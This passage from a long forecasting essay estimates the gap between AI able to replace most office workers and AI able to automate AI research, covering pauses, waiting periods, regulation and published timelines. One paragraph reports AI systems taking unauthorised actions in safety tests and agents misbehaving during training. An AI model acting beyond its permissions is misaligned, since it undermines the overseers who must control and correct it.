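Governments have mostly acted on releases. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A company that cooperates fully might lose a month of sales, or none if it would have spent that month on its own tests anyway. The order gives the government much less insight into what companies do with a model before they offer it for release, which was Kasten's main concern.

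The government can also act without a company's consent. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

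| Delay in 2026 | What it held up | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Release | About 4 months |
| US government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Sales | 19 days |
| Early government access | Release | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI pauses GPT-6 Astra | Training | Just over 2 weeks |
| Anthropic postpones its next model | Training | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's internal waiting period | Use in capability research | 14 days per model |

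The longest delay in the table was to a release. The known delays to training have lasted weeks, though some could still grow. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also reportedly on hold in mid-September.

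### What a waiting period would do

Amodei wants Congress to make every leading US laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also grow.

A 60-day wait sets a laboratory back by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes overall progress 20% faster than the last one did. During the wait, the laboratory works at 1/1.2, or 83%, of the pace the new model would allow, so it loses 10 days of progress. With four models a year, it loses about 40 days. It would lose about two months a year with 90-day waits and about nine days with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

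The loss grows as AI becomes more useful for research. If each new model made progress 50% faster, the loss would be 80 days a year with the 60-day wait and four months a year with the 90-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

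Their figures are for superintelligence, so they are probably too high for the time from soft AGI to SAR. Much of the slowdown from waiting comes later, when AI does most of the research and each new model adds more. The figures also depend on companies obeying the rule. A company could reduce the delay by releasing smaller updates that don't count as new frontier models, or by describing capability research as safety research.

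Amodei's other proposals could cause longer delays. He wants regulators to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. A regulator with that power could stop a laboratory's research until the laboratory met a safety standard, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### Why competition limits the delay

If only one company waits, it can postpone the date when AI first reaches a threshold by no more than its lead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and waits six months. The rival reaches the threshold after three months, so the other three months of waiting change only which company is first. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay by one of them postpones the date by about three months at most.

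The same reasoning applies to a US law that doesn't bind China. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so even a long American pause might delay the first arrival of SAR anywhere by no more than that. Freedom Bunker notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index, which suggests a shorter lead. But that comparison leaves out the much stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have but haven't released. Followers may also slow down when the leaders do, since they can no longer copy the leaders' latest ideas.

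Companies also have strong reasons not to wait for long. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, with the warning that the company will lose to rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The November steps went somewhat further than that, though they are small enough that a company near the front could take them without falling far behind.

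Congress seems unlikely to change this soon. A draft bill from June 2026 by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require independent audits of leading developers, and an aide said the final version would force companies to do what the auditors judged necessary. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet but doubted it would pass, because Democrats opposed it and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The bill would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. If states keep that freedom, a single large state could slow AI development even if Congress doesn't.

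### Why incidents could make it longer

Delays could be longer because AI incidents keep giving people new reasons to demand them. According to Freedom Bunker, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests in late July and saw AI do things it had no permission to do in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks amid alarming cases of its agents misbehaving. However, Anthropic says no incident prompted its own training delay.

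The July incident did little economic damage, yet it helped persuade the heads of several competing companies to publicly support a slowdown. An attack that shut down hospitals or banks would put far more pressure on them and on politicians. The June withdrawal shows the US government can take a model off the market quickly, even under a president who opposes slowing down. It might restrict internal use just as quickly if it believed a lab had lost control of its AI.

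However, OpenAI's pause was short, and an accident wouldn't necessarily lead to restrictions that lengthen the gap. If customers misused a model, the natural response would be to restrict its release, which would delay office automation. Only an incident inside a laboratory, or one caused by an AI acting on its own, would clearly be a reason for rules on training and internal use.

### Proposals for a longer pause

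Some people want to pause frontier development entirely. In June, Anthropic asked for the world to have the option to pause temporarily. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, describes such an agreement. According to Semafor's summary, the US and China would cooperate to pause frontier research for a couple of years, with measures to stop either from cheating. Companies could keep building data centres and using existing AI throughout the economy.

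If the pause began after soft AGI but before SAR, it would add about two years to the gap. If it began shortly before soft AGI, companies might still reach that threshold during the pause by giving existing models better tools and access to company records. A pause could therefore create a long positive gap even if the two thresholds would otherwise have been weeks apart.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If it became law, AI might automate most office work but never be allowed to take over AI research, depending on how the law defined superintelligence.

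The US and China are unlikely to agree to a pause before the end of 2028, with perhaps a 5% chance. Both governments rejected even the milder September proposal, and neither could easily verify that the other had stopped. They have started to cooperate on a smaller scale, with a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A US law with a waiting period is more likely, with perhaps a 20% chance by the same date, since at least two of the leading companies say they want federal rules.

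### Opposition to data centres

Even without a law about AI, local residents can slow it by objecting to the data centres it runs on. They usually worry about electricity prices, water and noise. By June 2026, the opposition was large enough that a committee of the House of Representatives blamed China for encouraging it, and Senator Elizabeth Warren was pursuing a tax on data centres.

Even widespread opposition would cause a fairly short delay while the supply of chips is growing quickly. Suppose computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, and opposition delays a tenth of new capacity by a year. The industry then has about 93% of the capacity it would have had, which puts it three weeks behind. If opposition delays a third of new capacity by a year, the industry has 77% and is about two and a half months behind. The delay to research would be shorter, especially if companies gave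 research a larger share of their chips.

Opposition also takes time to have an effect. Many of the chips that companies will use in 2027 are going into buildings already finished or under construction, so objections to new sites matter mostly for thresholds reached in 2028 or later. Like any shortage of compute, one caused by these objections would probably hold up research more than office work.

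### A range for each brake

The ranges in the table assume that the brake applies. Those for release rules date soft AGI from when employers can buy it. If the forecaster instead dates it from when AI is capable enough, these rules barely change the gap. The ranges for research rules count only delays between soft AGI and SAR. Delays can overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add them up.

| Brake | Delay | Effect on a positive gap |
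|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | 0–1 month | Shortens it by 0–1 month |
| Company or government holds back a model | 1–4 months | Shortens it by 1–4 months, or reverses it |
| Anthropic's 14-day internal wait | 0.3–0.6 months per year of research | Lengthens it by the same amount |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | 1–4 months per year of research | Lengthens it by the same amount |
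| One company delays training | 0.5–3 months | Lengthens it by 0–3 months |
| US-wide limit on training, without China | 3–12 months | Lengthens it by up to 12 months |
| Pause by the US and China | About 24 months | Lengthens it by up to 24 months |
| Opposition to data centres | 0–2 months, mostly from 2028 | Lengthens it by 0–1 month |

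## What published forecasts say about the order and the gap

No forecaster has published dates for both events that define the gap: AI becoming able to replace most knowledge workers, and AI becoming able to take over AI research. Most date only one of them, or date automated research alongside something much harder than ordinary office work. These forecasts are still useful evidence about the order, but how they define each event matters as much as the date they give.

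### Davidson's model of 2023

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of AI progress for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts as automatable if firms would profit from reorganising it around AI and could do so within a year, and if there are enough chips for AI to replace everyone who does it. He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as driverless cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

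He estimated how much more "effective compute" (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) would be needed to train the more capable AI, and how fast effective compute would grow. His best guess was that it would take 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. Modelling human investment in more detail raised this to 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research and economic growth cut it to five.

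Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs. The median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. He expected AI to become far better than people at nearly everything less than a year after it could do all cognitive work, because AI that capable would increase research effort more than tenfold.

The model is weak evidence about the order, because Davidson assumed that research on AI software and chips is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. That assumption tends to make research come first in the model. The model also measures automation by tasks, although Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises it in terms of jobs. AI could do 60% of the tasks in every job and still be unable to replace anyone.

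Davidson's model originally gave a median of 2043 for AI able to do all cognitive tasks. With newer data on compute and methods, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who criticizes Davidson and an earlier forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, for assuming that methods improved by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. The criticism seems too harsh on Davidson, whose report has efficiency doubling about once a year.

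The three-year interval is easier to reuse. If AI reached the 20% mark in early 2026, around the time it overtook professionals on GDPval, then by Davidson's median it would automate all cognitive tasks in early 2029. Soft AGI would come somewhat sooner, since it only requires AI to replace most knowledge workers.

### From *AI 2027* to a slower model

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over research first and the rest of the economy soon afterwards. Co-author Eli Lifland describes the scenario in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. Superintelligence follows about a year later, and robots that build more robots transform the physical economy in 2028.

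The AI 2027 scenario was faster than most of its authors expected. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. The other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

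In December 2025 the project replaced its forecasting model, and its median for fully automated coding moved three to five years later. With Lifland's inputs, the delay was five years. About two of those years came from assuming that partly automated research speeds up progress less. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of research and contained a bug. Slower expected growth in compute and staff, treating experimental compute as a separate input, and revised estimates of other inputs each added about a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the new date for superintelligence was 2034.

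In the new model, AI first automates coding, then develops the research taste needed for SAR (the point at which a company would choose AI over the best human researchers), and then improves itself. The project says the model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly. The model's date for TED-AI, which outperforms top experts at virtually everything, is therefore mainly a date for research ability with an allowance added. If AI's research skills stopped carrying over to office work, that date would be much too early.

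### Three revisions in 2026

The project's forecasts then moved earlier again. The table shows the authors' median dates for the Automated Coder, which covers the engineering part of AI research.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

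Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the three had expected. They had thought the time horizon, the length of coding task AI can complete, was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo revised this to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

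In August they added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's inputs as an uplift of 2 at the time, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

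Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods pointed to similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to each method himself, though he says he chose them before calculating the results. The uncertainty around the medians is also wide. Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070 (Lifland and colleagues).

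Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected SAR in 2027; Lifland's median had been about 2030. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they exclude any delay from safeguards or politics.

### Why the November revision was so large

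The August inputs show why the project's model gave so little chance to the 1.7-fold speedup that the project later derived from METR's report. If coding uplift was 2 in August and the gain above 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have been about 2.5 in November. Even if AI had sped up all research work that much, the simple calculation applied earlier to Anthropic's staff polls gives overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The project considered several explanations for the model's error, including wrong inputs and missing parts, but reached no firm conclusion.

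The new forecast rests partly on simple extrapolations, each of which extends a recent trend until it reaches the level expected of SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
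| The extra uplift from each ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of research that speeds itself up | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date because the runs that match the 1.7 figure usually start with better research taste, and because the model, unlike most of the simple methods, lets AI speed up its own progress further. When the project also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the runs that meet both requirements have slower growth.

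These six pieces of evidence overlap. Several use the same staff polls or METR's estimate, and nearly all depend on data from Anthropic. Davidson's simple model assumes that automated research keeps speeding itself up, which is far from certain. Selecting runs that match one measurement is reasonable if the measurement is right, but it leaves a small and unusual set of runs. If AI's true contribution were 1.2, it would roughly fit the model's predictions, and the August dates would be a better guide.

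Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, because METR mostly confirmed what company staff had been saying. That is a good argument against a very large revision in November, at least for anyone who already took the staff's statements seriously.

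The project expects AI to automate research before all white-collar work, or at about the same time. But its forecast is consistent with soft AGI coming first, because TED-AI is a much higher standard than soft AGI. For example, AI could become able to replace most office workers in mid-2027, reach SAR in the autumn and become TED-AI at the end of the year. The forecast would then be correct, and soft AGI would still have come a few months before SAR.

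### Other forecasts of automated research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His test is stricter than SAR because it requires AI to do all of that work without people. Clark knows Anthropic's research well, but he has a financial interest in the company. He gives no date for the automation of office work, so his forecast doesn't show which would come first.

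According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He means AI much better than people at almost everything. He expects automating AI development to cause rapid progress, which might compress ten years of advances into one, so AI research would be automated first and everything else within months.

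Christiano was known for arguing that such a transition would be fairly slow, but he changed his mind after AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and the reports from METR and Anthropic. His one-in-three estimate is just below the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range, although superintelligence is a higher standard than TED-AI and his deadline is slightly earlier.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast in the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

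Patel (2026) still argues, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that people who believe a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs misunderstand those jobs, which require basic learning abilities that the models lack. Together, his two essays make a coherent case for a negative gap, in which AI research is automated without those abilities and the automated researchers then develop them. AI would have to become an excellent researcher while still learning less well on the job than an ordinary employee. That is possible, but research also requires people to learn from months of failed experiments.

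According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave a 90% chance in February 2026 of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and thought it might take only a few. This milestone covers both research and office work, so the forecast doesn't include an estimate of the gap between them. But Amodei added that even if the milestone isn't reached, AI would still do all the tasks whose results can be checked. In that case, AI would probably get further with AI research than with much of ordinary management.

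### A forecast for most office jobs

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, forecast something closer to soft AGI. His Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026 he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He reasoned that AI already knew enough for most of these jobs but was still easily confused and bad at working independently. He thought it would reach human level near the early end of his range if it improved at the pace of the time-horizon trend. He allowed for later dates in case memory, learning on the job or a shortage of compute proved harder to overcome.

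His test is more demanding than soft AGI. His dates are probably too late by his own reasoning, because he wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, and Lifland has since moved his median for SAR earlier by about three years.

Alexander estimates adoption separately, giving a 25% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it will within ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after it became useful in them. He shortens that period because AI has spread faster so far and could handle much of the installation and staff training itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay, though he notes that it delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

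He gives no date for automated AI research and describes recursive self-improvement as one of the biggest blanks in his thinking. But he does estimate how long it will take to get from AGI, as he defines it, to AI that is obviously better than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four, and 75% that it takes less than ten. If AI research were a typical field, AI would surpass the best researchers about four years after it could do most office jobs. But AI research is easier to check than work in most fields, so four years is better treated as a high estimate of how long it would lag behind office work.

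If we count only the jobs AI has actually taken over, the order is probably reversed. His median estimate for the adoption delay is ten years, while he expects AI to take four years to surpass human experts. In most of his scenarios, superhuman AI exists before offices have finished adopting ordinary AI.

### The sceptics

Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he expected AI that could do any remote job to be about 30 years away, so he has probably shortened his timelines a lot, although the two milestones may not be the same. These dates are little evidence about the order, but his argument, described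 earlier, that a full replacement for researchers needs nearly every office skill suggests that office work will be automated first.

In METR's 2025 forecasting pilot, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting events, gave 8%. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had already doubled in speed by late 2026, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to three. Both forecasts look low beside that estimate, though the comparison is approximate because Anthropic is one company and the pilot may have used a different baseline. The pilot is still useful as a record of what careful people expected before the recent evidence, but it doesn't give dates for SAR or soft AGI. AI could also take over research without tripling its pace if compute were scarce.

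Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the Interconnects newsletter, accepts much of the evidence for acceleration but doesn't expect it to lead to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train models across many chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier to run, but not to change the nature of the models dramatically. He suspects that colleagues who expect AI to surpass them are extrapolating from this engineering progress. If he is right, AI could reach the Automated Coder milestone soon and then remain well short of SAR. That would allow a long positive gap, provided that the same models were good enough to automate office work.

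Economists such as Cunningham and Trammell have mostly published conditions for self-improvement rather than dates. Their points about weak feedback and research that can't run in parallel are better reasons to doubt an early superintelligence than an early SAR. Cunningham and colleagues expect software to speed up before messier work, which is a reason to take seriously a negative gap, where self-improvement comes before white-collar automation.

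The "normal technology" view is sceptical mainly about AI's effects outside the laboratory. In a July 2026 talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He estimates that companies will take a couple of decades to reorganise, but this isn't a forecast of when AI will be able to do office work.

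He and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to be less useful than its test scores suggest. Second Thoughts quotes their example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, while much of a lawyer's work requires skills that a standardised test can't easily measure. The example is old, and newer tests such as GDPval are much closer to real work, though still incomplete.

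### Disagreements about facts and definitions

One test of whether a disagreement is factual is whether the forecasters would take opposite sides of a bet on the same event. Erdil and Kokotajlo would, because they give very different probabilities for the same outcome by the same deadline. So would Lifland and Zvi on SAR in 2027. Alexander's disagreement with Kokotajlo is also partly factual, because Alexander isn't convinced that research could keep accelerating if compute were scarce.

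Patel and Narayanan could both win their bets, because AI might match the best experts in every field by 2030 while most offices still employ people in 2035. They would disagree about facts only if Patel also predicted rapid adoption, or if Narayanan denied that AI could become that capable by 2030.

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast date by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that could do every task better than people should also be able to do every job, so the 69-year difference is unlikely to come from beliefs about AI's abilities. The respondents may have been thinking about laws, costs or public resistance when they read about occupations.

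The most important factual disagreement about the order is whether better AI research quickly leads to better office work. Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and Patel all expect it to, so they predict short negative gaps. Lambert doubts that improvements in engineering will produce fundamentally different models. Forecasters may also agree more than they appear to, because they use different milestones. Those who put research first compare it with AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and most of them could accept that AI will be able to replace an ordinary office worker sooner.

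Subtracting one forecaster's date from another's can be misleading. Subtracting Alexander's 2034 date for office work from Lifland's 2027 date for SAR would give a gap of minus seven years. But Alexander made his forecast before METR's report and Lifland made his afterwards, so much of the difference comes from who made each forecast and when. The table therefore compares each forecaster's dates only with their own other views.

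| Forecast | White-collar work | AI research | Implied order and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about 3 years; originally 2043 | Assumed somewhat easier to automate | Research tends to come first, by assumption |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence about a year after coding automation, wider economy from 2028 | Fully automated in 2027 | Negative, probably under a year |
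| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 | SAR likely in 2027 | Negative or near zero, but open for soft AGI |
| Clark, 2026 | No date | AI can build its successor: 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses": 90% within ten years | Same milestone | None stated |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of jobs: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | No date; superhuman in most fields about 4 years later | Open; if positive, perhaps up to 4 years |
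| Alexander, counting adoption | AI does half of jobs about 10 years after it could do 90% | As above | Probably negative, by several years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence: about 1 in 3 within a year | Automated on the way there | Negative, by months |
| Patel, November 2026 | Best experts in every field matched by 2030 | Best researchers matched within months or a couple of years | Negative, probably short |
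| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation: median 2040 | Intelligence explosion: about 20% before 2029 | Positive or near zero, from his argument about skills |
| METR pilot, 2025 | No date | Threefold acceleration by 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | None stated |
| Lambert, October 2026 | No date | Superhuman engineering in a few years, without general superintelligence | Open; could be long and positive |
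| Narayanan, July 2026 | Reorganisation of work takes a couple of decades | Possible, no date | Could be negative, if measured by jobs lost |

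## Calculating the gap and revising the estimate

No published forecast gives dates for both thresholds, so a forecaster has to calculate the gap from estimates of how far AI is from each threshold, how fast it is improving, and what might delay one threshold more than the other. The distances below are invented to illustrate the method and aren't predictions.

### Distance and speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used a similar method for *AI 2027*. They first estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then shortened that time to account for AI speeding up research. For example, they thought people alone might take four years to get from AI that codes better than the best engineers to AI that outperforms the best researchers. They estimated that AI would make methods improve 5 times as fast at the start of that period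 and 25 times as fast at the end, which would shorten it to about four months. They also gave a 15% chance of no wait, because the first AI to code that well might also outperform the best researchers. These numbers are out of date and use the older, stricter definition of SAR, but the method still works.

To calculate the gap, we can measure the distance to each threshold in years of progress at the old pace, which is Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. In August, before METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 15 points a year. If that is close to the old pace, a forecaster who thinks AI must gain 15 more points to replace most office workers would put soft AGI one year away at that pace.

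The starting speed is 1.7 times the old pace, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic. The growth in speed is based on another run of the model, in which Lifland and colleagues used a contribution of 1.2 in May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is a 1.4-fold rise, and at that rate the speed would double in a year.

Two estimates are weak evidence of a trend. Zvi mentions figures for Anthropic's overall acceleration of at least 1.5, then 1.7, then 1.9, all from the autumn of 2026, but they are based on different sets of models and don't show how quickly the speed itself was rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a reason to doubt that the speed rises steadily. Three of its four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, but two straight lines fitted them best, which suggests a single change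 of pace. Epoch AI links that change to the arrival of reasoning models.

If the speed does double every year, it is 1.7 × 2^t after t years. Adding up the progress between now and time T gives the distance covered:

w = 1.7 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

Here w is the distance in years at the old pace, T is the actual time in years, and ln 2 is about 0.69. AI covers about 2.5 years of old-pace progress in the first year and another 4.9 in the second. Solving for T gives the time AI needs to cover a given distance:

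T = log₂(1 + w × ln 2 / 1.7)

The gap is then

gap = (T for RSI + delays to RSI) − (T for soft AGI + delays to soft AGI + adoption lag)

A delay that affects both thresholds belongs in both brackets. Release delays count only if soft AGI is defined by what employers can buy, and the adoption lag counts only if soft AGI is defined by jobs replaced.

The first equation also converts published dates into distances. Between early December 2026 and the end of 2027, AI would make 2.7 years' worth of progress at the old pace. At these speeds, Lifland and colleagues, who expect SAR in 2027, must think the distance is probably shorter than 2.7 years. Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which implies a distance slightly longer than 2.7 years.

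### Three cases

| Case | Distance to soft AGI | Distance to RSI | Soft AGI | RSI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 year | 3 years | After 0.49 years (June 2027) | After 1.15 years (January 2028) | +8 months |
| Two | 3.5 years | 3 years | After 1.28 years (March 2028) | After 1.15 years (January 2028) | About −6 weeks |
| Three | 1 year, plus a 3-year adoption lag | 3 years | After 3.49 years (June 2030) | After 1.15 years (January 2028) | −2.3 years |

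In case one, the thresholds would be two years apart at the old pace. But AI is already improving at 2.4 times that pace when it reaches soft AGI and 3.8 times that pace when it reaches RSI, so the gap shrinks to about eight months. In case two, the gap shrinks from half a year to about six weeks.

Case three assumes the same technology as case one, but it counts office work as automated when AI actually replaces the workers rather than when it could. Faster research shortens the wait for RSI but not the adoption lag. Even with a lag of only one year, RSI would arrive four months before AI replaced office workers.

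The speed of improvement affects the size of the gap but not the order of the thresholds, because the calculation uses the same speed for both, so the closer one comes first. This would no longer hold if AI's research skills improved faster than its office skills. In case two, if office skills improved at only half the general speed once AI took over research, the gap would grow from six weeks to about three months. If office skills went back to improving at the old pace, the gap would be six months.

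### Adding the delays

The earlier estimate was that a compute shortage adds two to six months for each year of progress left between the thresholds, measured at the pace of progress when AI reaches the first threshold. In case one, the two remaining years of progress would take ten months at that faster pace, so the shortage adds 1.7 to 5 months.

Five months is best treated as an upper limit. Anthropic's supply of chips was already limited when METR measured its pace, so the starting speed already includes some of the delay. Yearly doubling is also a fairly cautious assumption, because under it those ten months of progress take eight months, longer than in the earlier calculation for a tenfold increase in research labour with an elasticity of 0.5.

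The table includes two safeguards. One is a three-month halt to research just before RSI, which is about the most that one company's delay is likely to add to the gap. The other is a two-year pause by the US and China.

| Gap in months | Case one | Case two | Case three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added delay | +8 | −1.5 | −28 |
| Severe compute shortage between the thresholds | +13 | −2.3 | −23 |
| Three-month halt just before RSI | +11 | −1.5 | −25 |
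| Two-year pause just before RSI | +32 | −1.5 | −4 |

In case two, a halt before RSI delays both thresholds equally, because office automation still depends on the same research. The order would change if companies could use the halt to reach soft AGI by giving existing models better tools. With a three-month halt, office automation would then come six weeks before RSI instead of six weeks after it. A halt just after RSI would delay office automation further. OpenAI's rules call for a halt at roughly that point, and if it lasted three months, office automation would come four and a half months after RSI.

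### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in case one, where the gap is otherwise about eight months.

| Assumption | Values tried | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 2.4 or 1.2 times the old pace | 6 or 10 |
| Growth in speed | Doubles every six months, or no growth | 5.5 or 14 |
| Distance to soft AGI | 2 years or 6 months | 3.5 or 11 |
| Distance to RSI | 1 year or 6 years | 0 or 15.5 |
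| Compute shortage | None or severe | 8 or 13 |
| Halt to research | None or three months | 8 or 11 |
| Two-year pause | No or yes | 8 or 32 |
| Three-year adoption lag | Left out or counted | 8 or −28 |

Whether to count the adoption lag affects the estimate by far the most, and that is a choice of definition. A two-year pause would have the second-largest effect, but it is unlikely. Among the ordinary technical assumptions, the distance to RSI matters most. If it were less than a year, RSI would come before white-collar automation.

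Of the technical assumptions, the starting speed affects the gap least, although most of the argument about METR's report has been over it. Replacing 1.7 with the lowest or highest plausible value changes the gap by less than two months. Whether the speed keeps growing matters more. If Epoch AI's straight lines are the better guide and the speed stays at 1.7, the gap is 14 months.

### Errors in combining forecasts

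Subtracting the median date for one threshold from the median date for the other can give the wrong gap, as the five simulated draws below show. Each draw is one equally likely future, with invented dates counted in months from now. A real simulation would use thousands of draws.

| Draw | Soft AGI | RSI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | 19 | +12 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | +12 |
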